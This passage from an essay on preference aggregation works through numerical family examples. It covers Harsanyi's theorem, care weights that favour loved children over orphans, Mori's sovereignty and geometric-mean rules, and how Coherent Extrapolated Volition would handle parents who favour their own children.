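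The pooled goal favors children over adults. Suppose an hour of help could raise Ana's welfare by 3 or Cleo's by 2. An impartial welfare goal would favor helping Ana, and Ana would agree, since she values the two equally. The pooled goal scores helping Ana at 3 and helping Cleo at 4, so it favors helping Cleo. No choice of positive weights would remove this bias. If a_Ana is the weight on Ana's utility and a_Cleo the weight on Cleo's, Ana's welfare has a total weight of a_Ana and Cleo's has a_Ana + a_Cleo, which is always larger. Even one grandmother who adds to a child's total could also upset the balance between the families.

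Concern for strangers can make these differences very small. The mother in *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* gives a weight of 1/10,000 to each person outside her family. If everyone in a world of eight billion people did the same, strangers would contribute about 800,000 to each person's total, and their family only a few more. A child's total would exceed a parent's by roughly one part in a million, so the pooled goal would be almost perfectly impartial, even though each mother would still trade thousands of strangers for one of her own children. But this depends on how much, and how evenly, people care about strangers. With a weight of one in a billion, strangers would contribute only 8, and the family's share would matter again.

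The primer also states that unanimous agreements are sure to raise total welfare if care is mutual (w_ij = w_ji) and everyone has the same total amount of care to give to the others involved. Mutual care makes each person's column the same as his or her row. If the rows have equal totals, so do the columns, and the sum of the u's is a fixed multiple of total welfare. In the three families, this would happen if each child gave his or her parent a weight of 1, which would bring every total to 2.

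Harsanyi's account of morality depends on this condition. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) distinguishes personal preferences, which for most people favour themselves, their families and their friends, from moral preferences, which by definition give the same weight to everyone's interests. He derives moral preferences by summing personal ones, using a symmetry axiom to give each person's utility the same weight. But in the example of the three families, equal weights on personal preferences give Cleo's interests twice the weight of Ana's. Summing personal preferences with equal weights therefore gives equal weight to everyone's interests only if everyone receives the same amount of care.

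### Two parents who do better with a joint rule

A parent might ask why she should accept a pooled goal that sends the tutor to someone else's child. Parfit's dilemma for two parents gives her a reason. Suppose each parent can spare either their own child a loss of 1 or the other's child a loss of 2, and neither knows what the other will do. The table shows how much loss each child avoids.

| | Ben helps Dan | Ben helps Cleo |
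|---|---|---|
| **Ana helps Cleo** | Cleo 1, Dan 1 | Cleo 3, Dan 0 |
| **Ana helps Dan** | Cleo 0, Dan 3 | Cleo 2, Dan 2 |

Suppose Ana cares only about her child, Cleo, and Ben cares only about his, Dan. Whatever Ben does, Cleo avoids one more unit of loss if Ana helps her, and the same is true of Ben and Dan. But if both parents help their own child, each child avoids a loss of only 1, whereas if each helps the other's child, each avoids a loss of 2. Ana and Ben therefore both have reason to adopt the joint rule "help whichever child you can help more", and to want an AI that acts for both of them to follow it. They can want this without becoming impartial, because each parent's own child does better under the rule.

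Harsanyi's assumptions partly support the joint rule but don't require it. Strong Pareto prevents the AI from having both parents favour their own child, because everyone prefers the outcome in which each helps the other's. But if the AI gives Ana's utility three times the weight of Ben's, it scores the joint rule at 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 and having both parents help Cleo at 3 × 3 = 9, so Dan gets nothing. It chooses the joint rule only if neither parent's weight is more than twice the other's.

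The dilemma also doesn't show that Ana should care about Dan. She would prefer to secretly help Cleo while Ben kept to the rule, because Cleo would then avoid a loss of 3. The rule appeals to her because Ben can do something for Cleo in return.

Suppose Femi's mother can't help anyone's child, but Ana and Ben can each spare Femi a loss of 3. An impartial rule would have both of them help Femi, because this would prevent a loss of 6, while the joint rule would prevent a total loss of only 4 for Cleo and Dan. But Cleo and Dan would then get no help, which Ana and Ben both consider worse than each parent favouring their own child. They would therefore leave Femi out of their agreement, whereas a sum that gave all three parents' utilities equal weight would help Femi. Mutual advantage thus supports pooling only among people who can help one another.

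### The weights and the units

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Weymark (1991), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen Debate on Utilitarianism*, describes Harsanyi's results as support for "weighted utilitarian" rules, and a weighted rule can favour anyone. One commenter on Mennen's post worried about a utility monster, a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else. Someone replied that a designer can multiply the monster's utility by a small number, which works but would also let a designer reduce the weight on Ben's utility.

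Equal weights don't solve the problem, because a value learner infers utilities from choices, and choices don't fix the scale of those utilities. If Ana's utilities were all ten times larger, she would still rank every lottery the same way. Equal weights therefore have no definite meaning until someone chooses a common unit. The care-weight model sets this unit by giving each person a weight of 1 on their own welfare. Suppose the designer instead gives everyone the same total amount of care, so that each row adds up to 1. Each parent then gives 1/2 to themselves and 1/2 to their child, and each child still gives 1 to themselves. Children now receive 1.5 and parents 0.5, so a child counts three times as much as a parent instead of twice, even though the families' choices are the same.

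Gustafsson and Kowalczyk fill the gap with a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Combined with the theorem, this means that the same utility function applies to everyone. But the principle makes sense only if we can compare one person's well-being with another's. It also constrains how the total treats well-being, so it imposes impartiality directly rather than deriving it from preferences like Ana's.

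Amartya Sen and Weymark separately objected that the utilities in the theorem might not measure welfare, even for a selfish person. They come from choices between lotteries, so they reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose each child's utility is the square root of his or her welfare. Summed welfare is the same whether Cleo and Dan have 5 units each or one has 10 and the other has none. But summed utility is about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one, so a system that maximises summed utility chooses the equal case. It gives priority to people who are worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

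Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but think the theorem still establishes a link between risk and inequality. The square-root function that favours an equal split also favours 5 units for certain over an even chance of 10 or nothing. The theorem leads to a simple sum of welfare only with the added premise that it is best for each person to maximise their expected welfare, without aversion to risk.

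Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi more strongly and treats the criticism as a minor dispute about words. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" probably did not refer to one precise quantity. People could say that a child was better off at one school than at another, but it was indeterminate what made one improvement twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a reasonable way to make the term precise, not confusing utility with some other quantity called well-being. He then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that reading.

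For Cleo and Dan, this dispute matters less than the choice of weights. A system that sums square roots gives extra help to whichever child is worse off, regardless of which child that is. Sen's objection therefore threatens the claim that the pooled goal is a sum of welfare more than the claim that it is impartial.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had another argument that supplies equal weights. He asked what an observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being in anyone's place. With n people, she has a probability of 1/n of being each of them, so if she maximises expected utility, she maximises the average

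(u_1 + … + u_n) / n

For a fixed population, this ranks options the same way as the sum with equal weights. Harsanyi thought a person could reason like this even if she knew her position, as long as she did her best to disregard it. John Rawls later used a similar device but reached very different conclusions, because he rejected this use of probabilities and had the parties choose by the worst position they might occupy.

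In the small-scale case of the hospital ward, Ana (Cleo's mother) and Femi's mother don't remember who they are, and each thinks she is equally likely to be either. A nurse has one dose of medicine, which would do Cleo one unit of good or Femi three. For each woman, the expected benefit to her own child is ½ × 1 = 0.5 if Cleo gets the dose and ½ × 3 = 1.5 if Femi does. Both choose Femi, though each wants only her own child to do well. Harsanyi's observer thus brings back the self-referring form, because she wants her own child to thrive, whoever she turns out to be.

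The observer is less clearly impartial between parents and children. Harsanyi wrote in 1955 that she should take on each person's attitudes and tastes as well as their circumstances. In the earlier example, an hour could raise Ana's welfare by 3 or Cleo's by 2, and the observer has a one-in-six chance of being each member of the three families. If she takes on Ana's love for Cleo, helping Ana is worth 3/6 to her and helping Cleo is worth 4/6, because she gains 2 whether she turns out to be Ana or Cleo. If she considers only how well her own life would go, helping Ana is worth 3/6 and helping Cleo only 2/6. The equal chances therefore give each person equal weight but don't determine what the observer should weigh. She arrives at an impartial welfare goal only if she sets aside people's partial attachments.

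The observer also has to compare being Ana when Cleo gets the school place with being Ben when Dan gets it. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes and upbringing. He pointed out that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when a family on a trip decides who most needs the last nut. He assumed that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same once an observer has allowed for differences in taste, education and so on. No one can test this assumption directly, but Harsanyi argued that people also rely on it when they believe that others have feelings at all.

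An "extended preference" is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, model extended preferences as rankings of centred worlds. Harsanyi claimed that everyone has the same extended preferences. If so, those preferences could settle how well off one person is compared with another. But reasonable people may disagree. Ana might think it worse to be a parent whose child misses out on the place than to be the child, and Ben might think the opposite. Someone would then have to combine their extended preferences before using them to compare Ana's utility with Ben's, so the pooling problem arises again at an earlier stage.

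On one proposal, a position is at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high. Greaves and Lederman object that this gives each person a veto. If a single rational and informed person thought education was bad for people, a life with more education would no longer be better than an otherwise similar life with less. In a sizable country, almost no two positions would be comparable. Greaves and Lederman call such a rule "spineless" and prove that any rule is spineless across a large range of positions if it respects unanimity, treats people alike, avoids cycles of better and worse, can handle sufficiently diverse preferences, and ranks each pair of positions based only on how people rank that pair.

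Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the last of these conditions, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count violates it, which is why adding a car park nobody ranked first could change the choice between schools A and B. This leaves Harsanyi a possible way out, but a defender of the observer would still have to find an acceptable rule that violates the condition, and Greaves and Lederman believe that other problems with extended preferences are fatal.

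They also note that Harsanyi's theorem applies to extended preferences themselves. If each person's ranking of lotteries over positions follows expected utility, and the combined ranking does too and satisfies strong Pareto, then the combined ranking must follow a weighted sum of people's extended utilities. They see nothing implausible in this result. But the theorem leaves these weights open too. If Ana and Ben disagree about what it is like to be each other, someone has to decide how much each opinion counts before the observer can compare their utilities.

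## The case that pooling counts some people more, and proposals to correct it

Pooling can favour a choice that lowers total welfare. In *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, an expensive toy raises a child's welfare by 10 units and lowers each parent's by 9, yet all three want it.

Changing the weights on the three preferences wouldn't help, since any sum with positive weights favours an option everybody prefers. A designer has to overrule a unanimous family to avoid the loss of 8.

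According to the primer, if nobody values another person's welfare above their own, a deal that everyone wants can lower total welfare only when at least two people lose from it. If only one person loses and still agrees, the others' gains must make up for the loss even after that person discounts them by his or her care weights, so the undiscounted gains are at least as large as the loss. Each parent compares the child's gain of 10 with his or her own loss of 9, and neither counts the other's loss. A grandfather who cared equally about all three would count both losses and refuse.

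Selfish parents would not have bought the toy, so more care can leave a family worse off. The primer tentatively suggests that more care usually raises total welfare, given a realistic mix of possible deals, but leaves the question open.

### A child with parents and a child without

When Cleo, Dan and Femi each had one devoted parent, pooling counted the three children equally. Suppose instead that the group consists of Ana, Cleo's father, Cleo and an orphan called Noor. Each of them gives a weight of 1 to themselves and to their own child, if they have one, and 0.01 to everyone else. (Cleo's parents are evidently not close.)

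| Who cares | Ana | Cleo's father | Cleo | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cleo's father | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cleo | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Noor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| **Care received** | 1.03 | 1.03 | 3.01 | 1.03 |

The pooled goal weights each person's welfare by how much care they receive, so a unit for Cleo counts about 2.9 times as much as a unit for Noor. If ten hours of tutoring would do Cleo 10 units of good or Noor 25, tutoring scores 30.1 for Cleo and 25.75 for Noor, and Cleo gets the tutor. Noor loses out because two people who would have put her first are dead, not because anyone in the group has anything against her.

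Adding Noor's parents to the pool with the same weights as Cleo's would remove the difference, and both girls would receive 3.03. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, uses a welfare function that includes the dead. It adds up the discounted utilities of past, present and future people, each of whom cares about their descendants' consumption. When the population grows at a constant rate, each generation's concern for its children cancels out its parents' concern for it, so altruism doesn't affect the social ranking. Eden finds that altruism's effect is negligible even with humanity's actual, uneven growth.

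This is reassuring about the balance between generations, and it suggests that pooling favours children over adults partly because it leaves out the adults' own parents. It helps Noor less, because a value learner can't observe her parents or ask them anything. And if a girl's parents had never cared about her, adding them to the pool wouldn't close the gap.

### Counting Cleo twice

Some economists and philosophers think the mistake is pooling other-regarding preferences (preferences about other people's outcomes) at all. Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 for leaving them out of welfare analysis. According to Mori's summary of the argument in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026), an analysis that weighs one person's concern for another's consumption counts that consumption twice. Mori also points to an essay by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin on the same objection. In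 care-weight notation, Cleo's utility contributes x_Cleo to the sum and Ana's contributes w·x_Cleo, so Cleo's welfare has a weight of 1 + w.

Whether this is a mistake depends partly on how Ana's concern for Cleo affects Ana's own welfare. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng distinguished in 1999 between feeling happier because someone else is doing well and simply wanting that person to do well. Suppose swimming lessons raise Cleo's welfare by 10, and Ana's pride raises her own by 2. Ana also gives Cleo's welfare a weight of 1, so her utility rises by 12. Their combined utility rises by 22, but their combined welfare rises by only 12. Ana's pride is a real benefit and belongs in the sum. The other 10 units of her utility are Cleo's benefit counted a second time. If Ana had moved abroad and never heard about the lessons, total welfare would rise by 10, but the pooled goal would still rise by 20.

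The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes what Bob prefers from what is good for Bob. If Bob skips dinner so that his son can eat, he gets what he prefers but is worse off. "Respect unanimity" can therefore mean that society should choose what everyone prefers, or that it should choose what is better for everyone. All three people prefer buying the toy, but it is worse for two of them, so only the preference reading requires buying it. Harsanyi's theorem yields a weighted sum of preferences on the preference reading and, if welfare also follows expected utility, a weighted sum of welfare on the welfare reading. In the welfare sum, Ana's wish for Cleo counts only through its effect on Ana's own life.

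A defender of pooling can argue that it counts each person's preference only once, just as an election counts one vote each from two people who choose the same candidate. Ana and Cleo have one preference each, and the two happen to agree. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness's review of experiments. They think it makes little sense to compute the best policies as if everyone cared only about their own consumption when many people are altruistic or dislike inequality. The paper adds that such preferences need not favour equity, since some people may want more of certain inequalities. Anyone who defends pooling by comparing it to voting has to pool those preferences too.

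The voting reply works if pooling is meant to find out what the group wants. It doesn't help someone who claims that pooling produces an impartial welfare goal, because the two parents' votes for Cleo make her count for more than Noor.

### Deferring to each person about their own life

Mori argues for setting other-regarding preferences aside on grounds of liberty. In Mori's model, each person has their own set of possible outcomes, such as schools or savings plans, and a state of society consists of one outcome for each person. *Individual sovereignty* requires that when two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, society ranks them as that person does.

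The model also assumes that people don't care how their own outcome correlates with everyone else's. Ana may mind whether Cleo and Noor win or lose together, but not whether her own luck coincides with theirs. Each person's utility then splits into two parts,

u_i = s_i(y_i) + o_i(y_−i)

where y_i is person i's own outcome and y_−i is the list of everyone else's. The function s_i captures i's self-regarding preferences and o_i captures the other-regarding ones. Mori's first theorem states that if society ranks lotteries by expected utility, it satisfies sovereignty exactly when its utility is

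U = b_1 s_1(y_1) + … + b_n s_n(y_n)

with every b_i positive. Concern for others has dropped out, except that it may help to set the weights.

The coin tosses behind Harsanyi's theorem also show why this result holds. Suppose that under one plan, heads gives Cleo and Noor decent schools and tails gives both of them poor ones. Under a second plan, the coin decides which girl gets a decent school and which gets a poor one. Each girl has an even chance of a decent school under either plan. Since the prospects of everyone except Cleo are the same under both plans, society must follow Cleo's preference. Her chances are the same too, and she doesn't care whether Noor's school matches hers, so she is indifferent and society must be as well. The value society places on a decent school for Cleo therefore can't depend on which school Noor attends. Repeating the argument for every person splits society's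 utility into separate parts, and sovereignty makes each part a multiple of that person's self-regarding utility.

Sovereignty matters most when people want things for others that those others don't want. Care weights apply only to welfare, so they can't express such preferences, which are common. Mori cites a 2007 finding by Jacobsson and colleagues that people would rather give others a health treatment than cash. Suppose piano lessons would lower Cleo's utility by 1 unit, and her two parents' wishes for them are worth 0.8 each. The preferences sum to +0.6, so a system that pools them makes Cleo play. Under Mori's theorem, the parents' 1.6 units don't count, so she can stop.

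The principle is much less attractive if Cleo is four and refuses to have a cut cleaned. The refusal affects only her, so society has to side with her. Mori counts a seat-belt law as paternalistic when it imposes more caution on passengers than they would choose for themselves, and many people who object to such a law for adults would still want one for small children. A designer could grant sovereignty only from a certain age, but would then have to decide whose preferences to use in place of Cleo's until she reaches it. Ana's are the obvious choice.

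The assumption about correlation also fits parents badly. If Ana enjoys a holiday only when Cleo is well, how much she values her own outcome depends on Cleo's, so her utility doesn't split into two parts. Mori notes a similar problem for schools, where a pupil's preference may depend on which other pupils attend.

When goods are scarce, the sovereignty principle may not apply to any choice. If Cleo and Noor are the only candidates for one school place and one of them must have it, no choice affects only one girl, so the principle does not restrict who gets it. If the school may leave the place empty, moving from "Cleo has it" to "nobody has it" changes only Cleo's outcome, and then moving to "Noor has it" changes only Noor's. Mori proves that the theorem holds whenever such single-person steps connect all the feasible outcomes.

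Disagreement about probabilities causes a different problem, because two people can each believe that a choice affects only their own prospects and want opposite things. Society can't defer to both, so Mori limits sovereignty to lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on.

### Weights from a geometric mean

Sovereignty leaves the weights b_i open, just as Harsanyi's theorem does. Mori's second theorem sets them by asking everyone how much each person's gains matter compared with each other person's. It assumes that everybody gives some positive weight to everybody else, and that they all accept each person's own view of what is good for that person, including his or her attitude to risk. There must be at least three people. Mori then imposes three axioms:

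- **Independence of outside concerns:** when a choice affects only certain people, society's ranking depends only on everyone's preferences about those people.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone has the same preferences over social outcomes, society has them too.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which preferences, so Cleo's concern for herself counts no more than someone else's equal concern for her.

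The only rule that satisfies all three gives person j the weight

b_j = (w_1j × w_2j × … × w_nj)^(1/n)

which is the geometric mean of column j in the grid of care weights.

The geometric mean is needed because exchange rates have to be consistent. Suppose half a town thinks a unit for Cleo is worth 4 for Noor, and a unit for Noor is worth 1 for Dan. The other half thinks a unit for Cleo is worth 1 for Noor, and a unit for Noor is worth 4 for Dan. Both halves therefore agree that a unit for Cleo is worth 4 for Dan. Ordinary averages give 2.5 for each disputed rate, which would make a unit for Cleo worth 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 for Dan. Geometric means give 2 for each, which keeps the agreed rate of 2 × 2 = 4.

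This rule also solves one of the problems Harsanyi left. When a designer sums utilities, changing the unit for Ana's utility changes how much her opinions count. Under the geometric mean, changing her unit multiplies every column by the same factor, so society's ranking stays the same.

For Noor, however, the result is worse than before. Ana, Cleo's father and Cleo each value a unit for Cleo at 100 units for Noor, and Noor values it at a hundredth of a unit for herself. The geometric mean of 100, 100, 100 and 1/100 is 10. Summing preferences made Cleo count about three times as much as Noor, and the geometric rule makes her count ten times as much. (As Mori points out, comparing two people's weights means something only once their utilities share a scale. Here the scale is welfare, and the result is that society would give up a sure gain for Noor in exchange for anything better than a one-in-ten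 chance of an equal gain for Cleo.)

The proposal also fails to correct the expensive toy example. Mori's theorem doesn't allow weights of zero, so where one family member was indifferent to another, the weight here is 0.01. The child's geometric mean is 1 and each parent's is about 0.046, so the toy scores 10 − 2 × 9 × 0.046, or about +9.2. Self-regarding utilities with equal weights would have given −8. The child's advantage returns, and is larger, because the parents' concern is removed from the sum but then used to set the weights.

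In a small group, one person's extreme indifference, real or pretended, can also change the geometric rule's ratio a great deal. If Ana's weight on Noor fell from 0.01 to one in a million, Cleo would count 100 times as much as Noor instead of ten times, while under the sum of preferences the ratio would barely change from 2.9.

In a larger group, people who are impartial between the two girls dilute the family's influence. Adding 96 strangers who each give both girls a weight of 0.01 reduces Cleo's advantage to about 2 to 1 under the sum of preferences and about 1.1 to 1 under the geometric rule. Pooling over a whole country would make it negligible under either method.

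Mori warns that the rule could give more weight to someone with many friends or a large family, and that society would inherit any prejudice people have about race, gender or class. Adding strangers to the group dilutes the advantage of having friends and family, but not the effect of a prejudice the strangers share. If the 96 strangers all valued Noor's welfare at half of Cleo's because she is an orphan, the geometric rule would favour Cleo by about 2.1 to 1, and adding more people with the same attitude would move the ratio towards 2, not 1. Mori suggests that if actual politics works somewhat like this rule, the danger of prejudice is a reason to have courts and constitutions that respond less directly to what people prefer.

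### Unanimity against sovereignty

Refusing the toy overrules a unanimous family to protect total welfare. Mori's rule can also overrule a unanimous group when doing so lowers total welfare. One of Mori's numerical examples shows this, and its three people can be thought of as a mother and two sons. The mother gives all three equal weight. Each son gives his mother and himself a weight of 1 and his brother a weight of 1/8. The geometric rule weights the mother at 1 and each son at 1/2.

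Suppose the mother can give up 8.5 units of welfare to provide each son with 8. She values the result at −8.5 + 16 = 7.5, and each son values it at −8.5 + 8 + 1 = 0.5. All three want her to do it, and total welfare would rise by 7.5. But the rule gives the gift a social value of −8.5 + 4 + 4 = −0.5 and therefore rejects it, which violates strong Pareto.

Mori keeps a strong version of liberty and gives up the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the two conflict if people may have any preferences at all, even when liberty means only that each person decides between at least one pair of alternatives. Many economists find the unanimity requirement less compelling once people have preferences about one another's lives.

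Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, find that if society keeps the requirement, its ranking must closely mirror people's ethical views. For example, how much people dislike income inequality among strangers places tight limits on how much the social ranking can penalize it. According to Mori, each person's utility in Eden and Piacquadio's model has a self-regarding part and an other-regarding part, and the other-regarding parts almost entirely determine any welfare function that rises with each person's utility.

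For example, suppose Cleo, now grown up, wants a motorbike, which is worth 1 to her. A million strangers would each rather she didn't have one, and each of their preferences is worth 0.00001. Their preferences add up to 10, so maximizing the pooled goal means taking the motorbike away, whereas Cleo keeps it under Mori's rule. Eden and Piacquadio describe their results as a new rationale for paternalism, since a ranking that respects unanimity must be paternalistic if people are paternalistic about one another's choices.

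A society that mirrors people's views will treat Noor almost equally, however partial Ana is, if most people think that orphans matter as much as other children, and worse if most people think otherwise. Her standing therefore depends on what strangers think of orphans, as it does under the geometric rule in a large population.

### Correcting preferences without deleting them

A less drastic remedy would keep Ana's preference for Cleo but give it less weight where others think it goes too far. *Aggregating Wrong Preferences* (Segal and Zhou, 2026) considers people who are unwilling to pool their preferences with others they regard as wrong, for instance because those preferences harm people or are morally unacceptable. They may still be willing to compromise with neighbours who think society should accept those preferences.

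Segal and Zhou describe two ways to correct preferences and combine them. In the first, each person corrects everyone's preferences using their own judgment and combines them into an overall view, and society then combines these views. In the second, society combines everyone's opinions about Ana's preference into one corrected version, does the same for Ben and the rest, and then combines the corrected versions.

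The order can matter. Suppose Ana, Ben and Femi's mother choose a plan for the school by majority vote at both stages. Each row shows what one of them thinks the three preferences would favour after correction.

| Whose opinion | Ana's preference | Ben's preference | Femi's mother's preference | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | For | For | Against | For |
| Ben | For | Against | For | For |
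| Femi's mother | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| **Majority** | For | Against | Against | |

Combining each person's opinions first gives two overall views in favour, so the plan passes, but combining opinions about each preference first gives two corrected preferences against, so it fails. Adding up the entries gives four out of nine in favour in either order. Segal and Zhou show that if both methods always produce the same social ranking, the rule must be a sum of functions of the corrected utilities.

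In the orphan case, a plain average would produce a compromise. Suppose Ana, Cleo's father and Cleo think each parent's wish for Cleo should count in full, and Noor thinks it shouldn't count at all. Each wish then counts at three quarters, and Cleo's total falls from 3.01 to 2.51. Noor is still far behind, because the people correcting the preferences are mostly the people who hold them. The result constrains how to add up corrected preferences, but the size of the correction depends on who takes part and what they regard as wrong.

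### What the parent loses

A designer who wants Cleo and Noor to count equally can sum self-regarding utilities with equal weights on a common welfare scale. This satisfies sovereignty and rejects the toy, but it also has consequences Ana would find hard to accept.

Suppose Ana values Cleo's welfare twice as much as her own and wants to give her a kidney, which would lower Ana's welfare by 12 and raise Cleo's by 10. Both of them want the transplant, but it would lower total welfare by 2, so the system opposes it. Individual sovereignty doesn't protect Ana's choice, because the transplant affects Cleo too, although it would protect her if she wanted to have the kidney removed and thrown away. The designer could avoid this by using the corrected sum only for shared resources, such as school places and public tutoring, and leaving people free to give away what is theirs. Ana could then donate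 her kidney, but her wish for Cleo would not affect who gets the tutor.

The correction also does not make the two girls equal in every choice. If Cleo and Noor would each gain 10 from the last school place, and Cleo's success would also make each of her parents happier by 2, giving the place to Cleo adds 14 to total welfare and giving it to Noor adds 10. An impartial welfare goal includes the parents' happiness because it includes everyone's, so Noor still loses the place even though Cleo's gain is counted only once.

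Yet this happiness is a poor substitute for what Ana wants. If a drug could give both parents the same 2 units of happiness after Noor got the place, their happiness would no longer count in Cleo's favor, and the two outcomes would score equally under the corrected goal. Ana would not think the drug answered her request. She was asking for Cleo to have the place, and on the corrected view only Cleo can make that claim.

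Ana might object that her wish was self-regarding all along. On Lewis's account, she wants to have the property of being the mother of a thriving child, and a property of Ana's looks like part of her own outcome. If the designer accepts this, her wish goes back into the sum and Cleo counts extra again. Accepting it also undermines Mori's theorem, since nobody can then change whether Cleo thrives while keeping Ana's outcome the same. If the designer rejects it, someone has to decide which of Ana's wishes are really about her. Her wish to read to Cleo at bedtime could plausibly stay in the sum, because reading to Cleo is something Ana does, but her wish that Cleo be able to read would have to be left out.

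## Whether idealised people would still favour their own

If Ana would correct her preference herself after thinking it over, nobody else would need to correct it. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) allows for this, because it extrapolates each person's wishes before looking for agreement. If reflection made every parent impartial, Ana and Ben would want the same thing, and Cleo would gain nothing from being loved by more people than Noor is. If parents still favoured their own children however long they thought about it, extrapolation would leave them in conflict.

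### How CEV looks for agreement

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this idea to everyone alive. An AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition means the AI also models how people would influence one another. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, describes the extrapolation as adding knowledge, considering more arguments, and improving self-knowledge and self-control.

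Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolated wish less reliable, and all three could apply to Ana's future attitude to Femi. Her attitude might depend on which arguments she happened to hear first (spread). She might regret helping Cleo and equally regret helping Femi (muddle). Or she might arrive at a view she couldn't understand today (distance).

The AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and clearly, and no strong disagreement opposes them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Steering humanity into a specific future also requires more agreement than keeping it out of one. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky began to suspect that these rules belonged to some later arrangement, because an AI that demanded compromise from the start might prevent people from ever choosing better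 rules.

The AI leaves things alone where people disagree. In Arbital's example, people may all want to avoid being destroyed by a machine that makes paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI stops the machine and doesn't interfere with the pizza. The weighted sum that Mennen recommends for CEV instead ranks every pair of outcomes, no matter how much people disagree.

School places are harder to leave to individual choice than pizzas, because one child's gain is another's loss. Arbital's closest example is a helper who can bring only one kind of juice to two people. The helper should bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, the helper should find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin or something similar to decide who wins.

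### Agreement in words and agreement on outcomes

Suppose for now that reflection leaves parents' wishes unchanged. Whether CEV finds agreement then depends on how it records those wishes. Imagine 100 parents, each with one child, and a single place at a good school.

| Form of the wish | What the parents want | Whether they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Ana wants Cleo to have the place, Ben wants Dan to have it, and so on | No, because each child has one supporter |
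| Self-referring | "My child has the place" | On the sentence, but a different outcome satisfies each parent |
| Generalised | The place does as much good as it can, whoever's child gets it | Yes, on giving it to the child who would gain most |

Yudkowsky wants the AI to act where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and Arbital's version has it act where people would want the same things. Neither specifies which form of a wish to compare. On Lewis's account of desire, Ana and Ben do want the same thing. But a designer who treated this as agreement would have to give all 100 parents what they wanted with only one place available.

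The named wishes are enough to produce agreement when there is enough for everyone. If the AI can vaccinate every child, all 100 parents support a programme that does so because it includes their own child, even though none of them has an impartial wish.

When there is only one place, the mothers agree on much less. Suppose Cleo and Femi are the only candidates, and the place would give Cleo 1 unit of welfare or Femi 3. Both mothers prefer a coin toss to leaving the place empty, but each would rather her own child got it. Arbital's coin toss would produce 2 units of welfare on average, while the generalised form would give the place to Femi and produce 3.

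Yudkowsky expects greater knowledge to bring people closer together, because many disagreements come from different guesses about the facts. But it can drive partial parents apart. Suppose neither mother knows whose child would gain 3 units and whose would gain 1. If the place goes to the child who would gain more, each mother expects ½ × 3 = 1.5 units for her own child. She expects only 1 from a coin toss, so both prefer the rule. After extrapolation, Ana knows that Cleo is the child who would gain 1. Cleo would get nothing under the rule and an expected 0.5 from a coin toss, so Ana now prefers the coin toss. Like Harsanyi's observer, the mothers had agreed because they didn't know their own positions.

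### What CEV provides for partial and selfish people

CEV would produce an impartial goal if something in it turned the self-referring form into the generalised one. The closest thing to such a step is Yudkowsky's answer to a character named Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky replies that he will delete the speaker's own name from any advice about building the AI, and asks what general policy people would then recommend.

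If the rule covered children's names too, it would strike out "give the place to Cleo" but not "let parents put their own children first", which contains no names. Deleting names would therefore only move Ana from the named form to the self-referring form. The rule also applies only to advice about how to build the AI. Once the AI is running, it extrapolates everything Ana cares about, including Cleo.

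The case of Dennis also shows how much bystanders can matter. Yudkowsky asks whether any third party would want him to listen to Dennis. Suppose 98 other parents have no child competing for the school place, and everyone gives other people's children a weight of 0.01. Each bystander prefers Femi by 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. Femi's mother prefers Femi by 2.99, and Ana prefers Cleo by 0.97. So 99 of the 100 parents favour Femi, although all are extremely partial. CEV might count this as agreement, but Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing Ana's strong objection against 98 faint preferences.

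He does give a reason to expect kind wishes to win. When two sides of a conflict hate each other, their wishes cancel out, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Ana's love for Cleo fits neither case, because it adds to Ben's love for Dan when there are two places and works against it when there is only one.

Extrapolating people towards who they wish they were could make Ana impartial only if she wished to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. The AI leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because he rejects the motive. Ana might be ashamed of lying to get Cleo a place, but she probably doesn't hope to outgrow loving Cleo more than Femi. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to count only the desires a person would want it to count, and Ana would want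 it to count her preference for Cleo. In Dai's terms, this kind of extrapolation is closer to freezing her values than to rewinding them.

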